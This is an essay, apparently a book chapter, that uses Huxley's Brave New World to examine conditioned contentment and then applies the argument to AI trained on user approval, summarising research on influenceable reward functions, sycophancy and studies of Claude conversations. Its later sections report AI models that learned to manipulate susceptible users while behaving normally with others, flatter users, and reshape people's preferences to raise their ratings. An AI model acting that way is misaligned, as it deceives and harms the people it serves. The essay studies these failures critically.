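In chapters 16 and 17, Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, defends all this to John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico reading Shakespeare. Together with what Mond tells some students earlier in the book, his case runs roughly as follows:

1. Without stability, people suffer and die in enormous numbers.
2. A society is stable only if its members are content.
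3. People are content if they get what they want and never want what they can't get.
4. Serious art, free science and religion encourage feelings and desires that the society can't satisfy.
5. Stability and happiness are worth more than art, science and religion.
6. So a society should give up art, science and religion.

Mond supports the first premise with the Nine Years' War, which included anthrax bombs, and with the claim that half the world would starve within three years if the factories stopped. He supports the second and third with two experiments. The Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000. In Ireland the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, which caused unrest and a large rise in soma consumption.

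These experiments are weaker evidence than Mond thinks. The Hatchery had bred and trained the Alphas for Alpha work, so it is unsurprising that they fought over who should dig the fields. The Irish workers had learned to hate solitude and had no serious books, and anyone in that position would find extra free time tedious. Both results show that people conditioned for the World State do badly outside its arrangements. To support his conclusion, Mond would need to know how people with an ordinary upbringing would have managed.

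The fifth premise is a judgement of value. Mond admits that his society has given up good things, but he thinks the sacrifice was worth making. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel. He thinks God quite probably exists. He was a promising physicist and sometimes regrets giving up science. Earlier in the novel, he suppresses a brilliant biology paper because it might lead readers to think that life has some purpose beyond happiness, an idea he considers quite possibly true.

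The Savage quotes Shakespeare's line that "value dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing's worth does not depend only on whether someone prizes it, a view close to an objective-list theory. The Savage suggests that a life of easy pleasures may degrade a man who enjoys it. Mond asks what position such a man has fallen from, since he is a perfect citizen by the World State's standards, and adds that one has to stick to one set of assumptions. But Mond had earlier ranked *Othello* above the feelies, a judgment that relies on a different set.

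At the end the Savage claims the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what that includes, such as cancer, typhoid, hunger and torture, and the Savage claims them all. It is a splendid moment but a poor argument, because it accepts that people can't have Shakespeare without typhoid. The Savage needed only to challenge Mond's fourth premise, since a city can have both clean water and a theatre.

### What Huxley thought, and his other drug

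In a later foreword, Huxley said the story's most serious defect was that the Savage can choose only between an insane utopia and a primitive village that is hardly less strange. He also admitted that he often has the Savage speak more rationally than someone with that upbringing could.

By the time he wrote *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) had no doubt that his imaginary citizens lived in servitude and that chemical happiness made it acceptable to them. He expected future rulers to copy the World State more than the terror of George Orwell's *1984*, because he thought rewards control people more effectively than punishment. He also thought that the desire for freedom was waning even in democracies. His earlier views were less straightforward. *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (Farrell, 2023) discusses the eugenic and anti-democratic opinions he held around 1930,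 so readers can't assume that the younger Huxley rejected everything Mond stands for.

In *Island* (1962), published thirty years after *Brave New World*, Huxley described a good society that also uses a drug. The islanders of Pala take moksha-medicine on rare occasions to see themselves and the world more clearly. Schermer (2007), in *Brave New World versus Island*, argues that the dystopian picture dominates ethical debate about mood-altering drugs, and that comparing the two novels allows a more favourable view. She uses the comparison to ask whether people on such drugs are still authentically themselves, and warns against limiting the debate to utopia and dystopia.

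The comparison usefully shifts attention from the fact that people take a drug to how the drug affects their understanding of their own lives. When the Savage leaves Lenina on her roof without explanation, she takes a gramme and a half of soma and goes to bed. The drug spares her a miserable night but doesn't help her understand him, and she is just as baffled the next time they meet. A drug that helped her think about what had happened might have been less pleasant but done her more good.

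### Three readings of the contented citizens

Many readers think the citizens are badly off, whatever they say. Bernard and his friend Helmholtz Watson are poor evidence for this, because their conditioning has not fully worked. A better example is an Epsilon who operates a lift. When he reaches the roof, he steps into warm sunlight and repeats "Roof!" in rapture. Then a loudspeaker orders him down, and he sinks back into his usual stupor. He is evidently capable of joy, but his job allows him only a few seconds of it at a time. Even a hedonist should say he could have had a better life.

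The Hatchery also injured the lift operator before he was born. If a careless doctor starved a healthy foetus of oxygen and the child grew up brain-damaged but cheerful, few people would tell her parents that she had lost nothing because she felt no loss. His case differs mainly in that the injury was deliberate.

Benito Hoover is harder to pity. He is good-natured, healthy and popular, and people say he could have got through life without ever touching soma. When he sees that Bernard is gloomy, he offers him a tablet. Of the goods on Griffin's list, he lacks deep relationships and probably understanding, but he has a great deal of enjoyment. A second reading, on which the citizens are well off but their society is bad, fits him much better than it fits the lift operator. Both hedonists and their critics can accept this reading, since a society can treat some people appallingly while others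 in it flourish.

On a third reading, the citizens have lost nothing they could miss, so there is nothing to regret. David Pearce comes close to this view in "Brave New World?", an essay reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). In the section *Things Go Wrong*, he argues that calling a society of scientifically engineered bliss inherently wrong depends on "obscure metaphysics as well as questionable ethics". However, he considers the World State a sub-standard utopia because so many of its people are frustrated, humiliated or in tears, and he expects that much happier people would be livelier and less likely to let their society stagnate.

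Pearce is right that engineered happiness need not come with castes and censorship. But the third reading depends on inferring that people have lost nothing because they miss nothing. The brain-damaged child is a counterexample that involves no metaphysics about sin. A hedonist can also reject the inference. If Deltas would have enjoyed books and flowers more than they enjoy Electro-magnetic Golf, the shocks deprived them of pleasure, even though they now recoil from books and flowers.

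### Acceptance that power has produced

The political essays of the philosopher Bernard Williams, collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), give a reason to doubt that the citizens' approval justifies the system. Williams held that a state must first create order, and Mond would agree. But, as Sleat explains in *Bernard Williams and the Possibility of Realist Political Theory*, Williams thought the state must also offer each of its subjects a justification of its power.

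A lack of complaints doesn't show that a state has justified its power to its people. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013) quotes Williams's remark that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". This leads to his critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count in its favour if the power being justified produced that acceptance. The principle doesn't imply that the power is illegitimate. Mond could still defend his rule by pointing out that nobody in London has typhoid, but he can't cite the Epsilons' agreement as support, because he made them agree.

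Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle conflicts with Williams's method. Williams, a political realist, wanted to derive political standards from practices within politics, but Aytac thinks the principle brings in a standard from outside politics, about how people should form their beliefs. If Aytac is right, Williams needs a different foundation for the principle. Someone who isn't a realist can still use it, because approval that a society produces in its own members isn't independent evidence in that society's favor.

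Williams draws a disclosure test from the principle, asking whether people would give up their belief that the system is fair if they properly understood how they acquired it. The Hindu widow Shakuntala would largely give up hers, and so would residents who trusted the city's broadcaster.

The test works badly in the World State, where conditioning is no secret. The Director gives students tours of the nurseries. When Lenina says she is glad she is not an Epsilon, her lover Henry Foster replies that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her equally thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. She is still glad, even though she knows this. As a small girl she once woke at night, heard the whispering under her pillow, and lay frightened and wondering about it for half an hour until it soothed her back to sleep.

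Lenina may not properly understand her history, but Bernard, a specialist in sleep-teaching, can say how often children hear each slogan and at what age. He rebels mainly when other people look down on him, and when he becomes popular for a while he finds the world much more satisfactory. If his understanding isn't good enough, it is hard to say whose would be, unless the test counts only people who go on to reject the system, which would decide the result in advance.

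The test is better kept separate from the principle. If people would give up a belief on learning where it came from, that is good evidence that their acceptance was spurious. If they would keep it, that shows little when the same power has also taught them to approve of its teaching, and the principle still applies to them.

A more useful test here is whether people would have approved just as warmly if those in power had wanted the opposite. One generation of Deltas learned to love flowers, and a later one learned to hate them. Both would endorse what they had learned, so their endorsement reflects the state's economic policy and is no evidence about flowers. Henry says much the same about caste. Neither he nor Lenina notices that his explanation also shows why her gladness is no evidence that a Beta's life is better than an Epsilon's.

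### Every society shapes its members

One objection is that democracies also teach children to approve of democracy. If any state influence invalidated people's acceptance, no government could use that acceptance to justify itself. Huxley's own good society, Pala in *Island*, would also fail this test. Mothers there use what one character calls Pavlov for a good purpose. They stroke their babies at the breast while introducing them to other people and animals and repeating the word "good", so that the babies will grow up friendly.

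Every adult's judgement has causes in childhood, so whether people's approval of their society counts as evidence for it depends on how much room those causes left for disapproval. Suppose a country's schools praise its parliament every week, but pupils can also read the parliament's enemies and hear their parents complain about it. Some later vote for a party that wants to abolish it, as all of them are free to do. If most still support the parliament at forty, their support is weak evidence in its favour, because they had a real chance to turn against it. In the World State, by contrast, the authorities shape people's desires before birth, play them the official verdict while they sleep, lock the other side's books in a safe and deport those who still disagree.

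Some cases between these two will be difficult. A state might allow every book but teach so little history that few people want to read one. The principle can't settle exactly how much to discount approval in such a state. But it gives a government that relies on approval a reason to protect its critics, because their freedom makes everyone else's approval worth citing.

### Contented people in a society that isn't flourishing

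A society can lack something important even if none of its members feels its absence or is worse off yet. For example, everyone may be doing well in a town that has no fire brigade and has never had a fire, but the town still lacks one of the healthy institutions that VanderWeele thinks a community needs.

Most citizens of the World State have no wish to dissent, so they are not frustrated, but they also never hear objections that might be correct. "A New Theory of Biology" may identify a serious mistake in how everyone lives. Mond admires the paper but puts its author under supervision.

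It also lacks what John Stuart Mill called experiments of living. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of life so that everyone can see them in practice and judge for themselves what each is worth. The Controllers do experiment, as in Cyprus and Ireland, but they choose what to try and decide what the results mean. If a few hundred Londoners could raise their own children in Cornwall, the rest could compare that life with their own.

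Citizens of the World State cannot choose to leave. Mond says that the most interesting people in the world live on the islands, but citizens go there only when the Controllers send them. When the Savage asks to join his friends on an island, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. The freedom to leave would matter even to people who never used it, because a rise in departures would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

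Soma also makes complaints less useful as a warning. In an ordinary city, bad housing makes people miserable, and they complain. The Controllers can still watch soma consumption, as they did in Ireland, but this reflects only what people still mind. They could never learn from it that Deltas would have loved reading. Only Mond and a few others know enough to make such comparisons, so two thousand million people depend on their judgement, and nobody can tell them when it is wrong.

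A hedonist can accept all of this as a point about risk, because a society that can't detect its mistakes may eventually make everyone miserable. Mond would answer that free societies produced the Nine Years' War. That is a serious reply, since a society whose people are starving isn't flourishing merely because it has newspapers and open borders. But it doesn't follow that a society without them is flourishing because its people are content.

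### The verdict on conditioning from birth

The city in route (e) does not starve embryos of oxygen or shock babies. Its conditioned residents' enjoyment is a real benefit, and so are the friends and useful work that many of them have.

Whether they are better off than they would have been with an ordinary upbringing depends on which desires the schools removed. A child whom the schools talked out of wanting a palace has probably gained, since she was never going to get one. But Marta could easily have had close friends and learned new things, at almost no cost to the city. Training her not to want them probably left her worse off than an ordinary resident with a 7 who has both. Conditioning is also harder to undo than the campaign to lower expectations, because Marta has no earlier standard to return to, whereas a tenant who has given up on a dry flat may remember wanting one.

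The average of 9 is almost no evidence of which of these describes most residents, because the schools would have produced it either way. The city could find out more by giving some of its children an ordinary upbringing, letting them see how people live elsewhere, and asking them at thirty what they think of the city. Until it allows something like that, it is not a flourishing city, even though many of its residents' lives may be going well.

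## Why systems trained on approval can change those who approve

Huxley's Controllers condition people deliberately. An AI system trained to win approval could change people in similar ways without anyone intending it.

Suppose tenants in the invented city get an AI assistant and rate its help every month from 0 to 10. Training makes behaviour more frequent if high ratings follow it. A tenant with a damp wall gives a 4. The assistant could raise her rating to 8 by pressing her landlord to repair the wall, which takes sixty messages and often fails. It could also get an 8 by telling her every few days that old buildings are always damp and that she is coping well, which takes ten messages and usually works. If training uses only the ratings, it will favour reassurance over repairs.

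*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training the assistant on her future satisfaction could lead it to soothe her health worries rather than encourage her to eat well. Alice would end up sincerely content with her fast food, but she might have been horrified by that outcome when she made the request.

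Developers can already train chatbots on signs of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users attach to a chatbot's replies, partly because hearts correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. Each heart is given to a single reply, so training on hearts mainly rewards replies that please at once. The method can also use other signals, such as whether a user returns the next day, which can reward a reply for its later effects on the person.

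### A person whose values can change

Researchers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes and the system receives a reward. The aim is to make the total reward as high as possible, and the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

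- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as whether a wall is damp.
- Θ (theta) is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
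- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to action a if it takes the world from state s to state s′.

Better conditions change s, while false news, a mood drug, lowered expectations and conditioning change θ. Either change can raise an approval score.

People also change without AI, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing. A system influences someone if it makes her cognitive states likely to develop differently than they would have under that policy.

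The model leaves open what the system should maximise. To settle this, a designer must first decide which version of the person scores each step, and the versions may disagree. Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every version the system could bring about.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. Bob's original self scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. But seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original self.

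Suppose the system maximises "real-time reward", which means that Bob scores each step by the values he has at that moment. The first piece of conspiracy content costs 100 points, and each later one earns 100:

| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system scores higher by converting Bob, even though his original self would have rated ten steps of this treatment at −1,000. The simplest desire theory has the same problem with implanted desires.

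Carroll and colleagues argue that defending the conversion by how much the converted Bob values the content assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points from another. They also consider letting the original Bob raise his penalty until the system would no longer convert him. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. A hedonist could avoid this contest by measuring how pleasant Bob's life is, but these scores record what he thinks of the system's actions, and he might approve of content that makes him frightened and angry.

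Bob is imaginary, so his case shows only that an approval score can reward this kind of influence, not how often real training does so. Training can reinforce a method of influence only if the system uses it during training and the later approval counts towards its score.

### Using Bob's original values

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the values Bob has at the start. Ten steps of conspiracy content then score −1,000 in total, so the system doesn't show it to him.

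But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him such content forever. If he later returned to his old self, the system would score more by converting him again, even though he would then object. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot uses a model of his preferences from a time when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the model every few months might not help, because the chatbot may already have strengthened the preferences that the update records.

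Scoring an assistant by a person's initial values can also push the person away from those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue it until his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores every step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its score still depends on the young Derek's ambition.

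### Planning less far ahead

Converting Bob brings no net gain within two steps, so another remedy is to shorten the system's horizon, the number of future steps that count towards its score. This rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon, and it can remove the incentive for influence that is slower or sacrifices more of the score.

However, some influence raises a system's score immediately. A sensational headline gets a click today but leaves the reader more cynical about tomorrow's recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step keeps choosing such headlines because its score doesn't include the later loss of trust. A longer horizon includes that loss, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon also won't lead Bob away from conspiracy theories if he already believes them, because showing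 him more conspiracy content is still the best next step for the system's score.

The original problem returns when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always cause the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system loses 1,000 points in complaints by changing a woman's tastes, then gains one extra point a day. The gains exceed the loss in less than three years.

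### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose approval counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Converting him pays if later approval outweighs his first objections |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Any influence pays if it wins him over by then |
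| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | It can lock him into old values or push him into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have become without the system | It gives up on helping his values develop further, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided his values develop as they would have without the system | It may leave the system little to do |
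| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | It still favours clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version whom the designer considers the right judge | Somebody has to choose that version, and pursuing its aims can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of him that the system could bring about | Often only doing nothing passes |

Under final reward, the system gets more reward by converting Bob, even with a horizon of one step. If it does nothing, the original Bob gives it +10, but if it converts him, the new Bob looks back and gives it +100.

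Carroll and colleagues think several current methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time are close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots, people compare replies after reading them, which is more like final reward. A flattering reply, or one whose weaknesses are hard to see, can therefore win the comparison. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow people's idealized wishes, is a form of privileged reward.

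Carroll and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a cleverer formula would solve the problem. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exercise energises her, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no formula that uses only these numbers can give different answers for the two cases.

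Bob and Diana differ in ways that the numbers leave out. Conspiracy theories are usually false, whereas Diana presumably knows what exercise does for her and can switch the trainer off. A designer could add such facts to the model, but she would first have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could record every relevant fact for a system that deals with many kinds of people and subjects.

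### Acting only where every version agrees

ParetoUD is their most cautious proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person expects it to score at least as well as doing nothing. The designer then picks one of these policies that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another.

Over three steps, the original Bob gives doing nothing a total of 30. Showing him even one piece of conspiracy content would lower his total to −80, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes. This is the right answer for Bob. But the rule protects each version of him only from being worse off than if the system did nothing, and a version may hate that outcome too. The converted Bob gives three steps of doing nothing −300.

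The rule also gives a veto to people who may never exist. Suppose the tenants' assistant could make a tenant resent any workman entering her home. That possible tenant would score a repair below doing nothing, so the assistant may not arrange one, even if the actual tenant is begging for it. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more possible people have a veto, so a very persuasive system might be allowed to do almost nothing.

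Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is conservative. If it permits nothing useful, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That is sensible to ask about a machine that recommends videos, but the rule would be a poor reason not to fix the tenant's damp wall.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and argue that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction too often. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and want to govern it. Their version separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the way designers have it present information and options. The system tries to improve her true well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints:

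- It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- At the end of the period, she should endorse how things went.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not grow.
- When it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

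Heathwood's complacency pill shows why one constraint would not be enough. Someone who has taken it endorses a life she would once have refused, and her wants may fully match her values. The pill can do this without giving her any false beliefs about the facts. The limit on influence would stop a system from giving her the pill, because it changes her preferences so much.

That limit has its own drawbacks. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance from the baseline over every step, so a lasting change counts again each time. With weekly steps, a change of size 1 would use 52 units of the allowance in a year, even if it were a love of reading that a pupil had acquired from an AI tutor. They account for this by letting the baseline vary, so in education, for example, it might be what a human tutor would have done. But whoever picks the baseline decides which changes count as excessive. Kanwal and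 Tran accept that their constraints rest on value judgements and that other sets are possible. They also say a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

The model can also cover more than one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how closely AI systems should follow a population's values as circumstances change and people influence one another. This matters in a city where every tenant uses the same assistant, because if it teaches them all that damp is normal, no neighbour will be left to tell them otherwise.

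### Training for something other than approval

Some researchers would stop treating approval as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that people who rate chatbot replies for a company usually judge them by whether they are helpful and harmless, which are standards for the role of an assistant, rather than by what they personally want (summarised in Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, *Positive Alignment*, 2026). The paper proposes holding each system to explicit standards suited to its role, which the people affected would help to set. An AI tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching, and an AI mediator would follow standards of fairness. Preferences would still be useful data but no longer the goal, much as Hausman and McPherson treat them as evidence of welfare.

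Under such standards, an AI tutor gets no credit just for making a pupil like it. But someone still has to judge whether it taught well. Training that rewards the tutor for favourable verdicts may favour lessons that impress the judges, which recreates the original problem with the judges' approval in place of the pupil's.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They note that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. But they fear that promoting a company's idea of the good life could become paternalistic, so they want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide which goals a system should help them pursue. A person might ask the system to hold her to her long-term plans but keep the final decision herself,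 as she might when taking advice from a doctor or lawyer.

This would have helped Alice, whose first request was such an instruction, but she later gave a different one. If the assistant always follows her first instruction, she risks lock-in, and if it follows the latest one, it can gain by changing her mind. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and they leave the question open. Marta, the contented parcel sorter, is a harder case because, if asked to write her own account of flourishing, she would describe her quiet evenings.

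### Whether a flourishing score is safer

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring flourishing in six areas: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would combine the results into a score, F, and include it in what AI systems maximise:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π stands for a conventional target such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes material goods abundant. They also define "Return on Flourishing" as the change in F divided by the resources spent to produce it.

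If F came only from questionnaires, a system could raise it in the same ways it raises approval. Suppose an assistant persuades a lonely man that it is his best friend and that solitude is a spiritual gift. He loses touch with everyone he knew, and his rating for relationships falls from 6 to 4, but his ratings for emotional and spiritual well-being each rise from 6 to 9. With six equal weights, F rises by (3 + 3 − 2) / 6, or about 0.67 points.

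Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards against this. They say an intervention with a positive total should still fail if any area falls below an agreed threshold or any group suffers an unacceptable loss. The assistant would fail a threshold of 5 for relationships, unless it also persuaded the man to rate his relationships at 9. They would therefore combine questionnaires with other evidence, such as how much time people spend with others and whether they take part in community groups. They point out that someone's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends less time with loved ones and has fewer people to call when she is ill.

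Behavioural evidence is harder to fake by reassuring people, but a system can still distort it. Sickness absence falls when workers are healthier, but also when someone persuades them to come to work ill. Ruan and colleagues warn that more absence can mean either worse health or better access to care.

An approval score can reward a system for lowering people's standards, but even a perfectly accurate flourishing score could reward it for changing people to fit someone else's standards. A man who has lived contentedly alone for thirty years would raise F if an assistant gradually made him sociable enough to join three clubs. His new friendships would be real, so he may well gain from them, as Ruth did from the goods her planner taught her to love. But he never asked for a new temperament, and on Haybron's view his old life may have suited him better.

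It matters whether developers use the score to train a system or only to check it. Ruan and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, while its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. Their method would have the company redesign the workplace before expanding the system. Used this way, the score can reveal damage that the training overlooked, and nobody has rewarded the AI for making the score look good. Training the AI to maximise R would remove that advantage. Ruan and colleagues say that Return on Flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function", but this caution fits poorly with a formula in which F eventually becomes the main thing a system maximises.

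Laukkonen and colleagues suggest checking whether an assistant serves as a scaffold or a crutch, which would be harder to game. A good assistant helps a user finish a task and teaches her to do it alone later. An examiner can test this by taking the assistant away and giving the user a similar task, which reassurance alone won't help her complete. But the check works only for things people can learn to do. It could show whether the tenant can now write an effective complaint to her landlord, but not whether she was right to stop minding the damp.

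## What studies of AI assistants show about approval and benefit

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated them. The models looked for three kinds of distortion:

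- Beliefs: Claude might confirm a woman's suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgements: she might let Claude decide whether her husband is a bad person.
- Actions: she might send her husband a message that Claude wrote and that doesn't express what she cares about.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone really values. A flagged conversation therefore need not have harmed anyone, just as a doctor could mislead her patients but may never do so.

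The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users had visibly adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had visibly acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

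### What the thumbs-up ratings show

Claude's users can give its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements and those with the same potential to distort actions. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where their value judgements or actions had visibly been distorted.

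The high ratings from people with false beliefs are unsurprising, since most of them still held those beliefs and had no reason to complain. These people resemble the city's residents who trust the false news. The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the AI models often identified distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret taking advice are unlikely to approve of it.

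These ratings can't show that users prefer distortion, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In a hypothetical case, people who want reassurance about a relationship approve of 80 per cent of replies of any kind, while people who want criticism approve of 60 per cent. If the first group is more common in flagged conversations than in others, the flagged conversations will get better ratings even though nobody liked the flagged replies more than they would have liked other replies. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects don't explain it, but people who ask about the same subject can still differ in this way. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and they rarely come back months later to revise it.

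The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during the period, especially from about June 2025. Possible causes include new versions of Claude, changes in who left ratings, and changes in how freely people confided in the chatbot.

### From ratings to training

In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that this can produce manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked only typical conversations could easily have missed this.

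The Claude ratings suggest that real people also approve of some replies that might mislead them. Whether training then encourages such replies depends on how developers use the ratings. They commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts they had designed to elicit distorting replies from a chatbot. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the one the preference model scored highest was chosen. Choosing from more replies changed the share of chosen replies that were distorting only slightly, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

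This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but it doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the test is weak evidence about a system trained only to get thumbs-up ratings. Choosing among replies that Claude already gives is a weaker test than training a model until it produces new ones. The AI that graded the replies also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

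### Flattery after a quarrel

Experiments can provide the comparison that ratings lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of disputes where members of an online forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong.

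Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with one of two versions of the chatbot GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

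People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in someone else's dispute and wrote to the other party. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

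In one of these two experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same reply. Those who thought a person had written it trusted the author more and rated the reply higher, but the reply changed both groups' views of the dispute equally. People's approval of an adviser is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

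The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare flattery with condemnation and include no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may have arisen because the critical version made people feel guilty. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The results can both be correct, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right, but the second suggests that flattery alone may have a smaller effect.

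It is also unclear whether the flattered participants were worse off. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged the writer to be in the wrong, but nobody established who was to blame for the real quarrels. A woman who stops apologising to a bullying brother, for example, may be better off. The results are stronger evidence that flattery can distort moral judgement than that it lowers well-being.

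People don't always prefer more flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated replies to conflicts at home and at work. Quality ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell when the replies became openly flattering. Experiments with only two kinds of reply can't detect such a peak. If this pattern is typical, training on ratings should favour moderate flattery, which may be harder for users to notice.

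### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, many about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

Users of the flattering version found it more understanding and helpful than users of the neutral version did. By the end, users of the flattering version were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, felt no less understood by them and were no less humble about their opinions. The two groups also did not differ in general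 mood.

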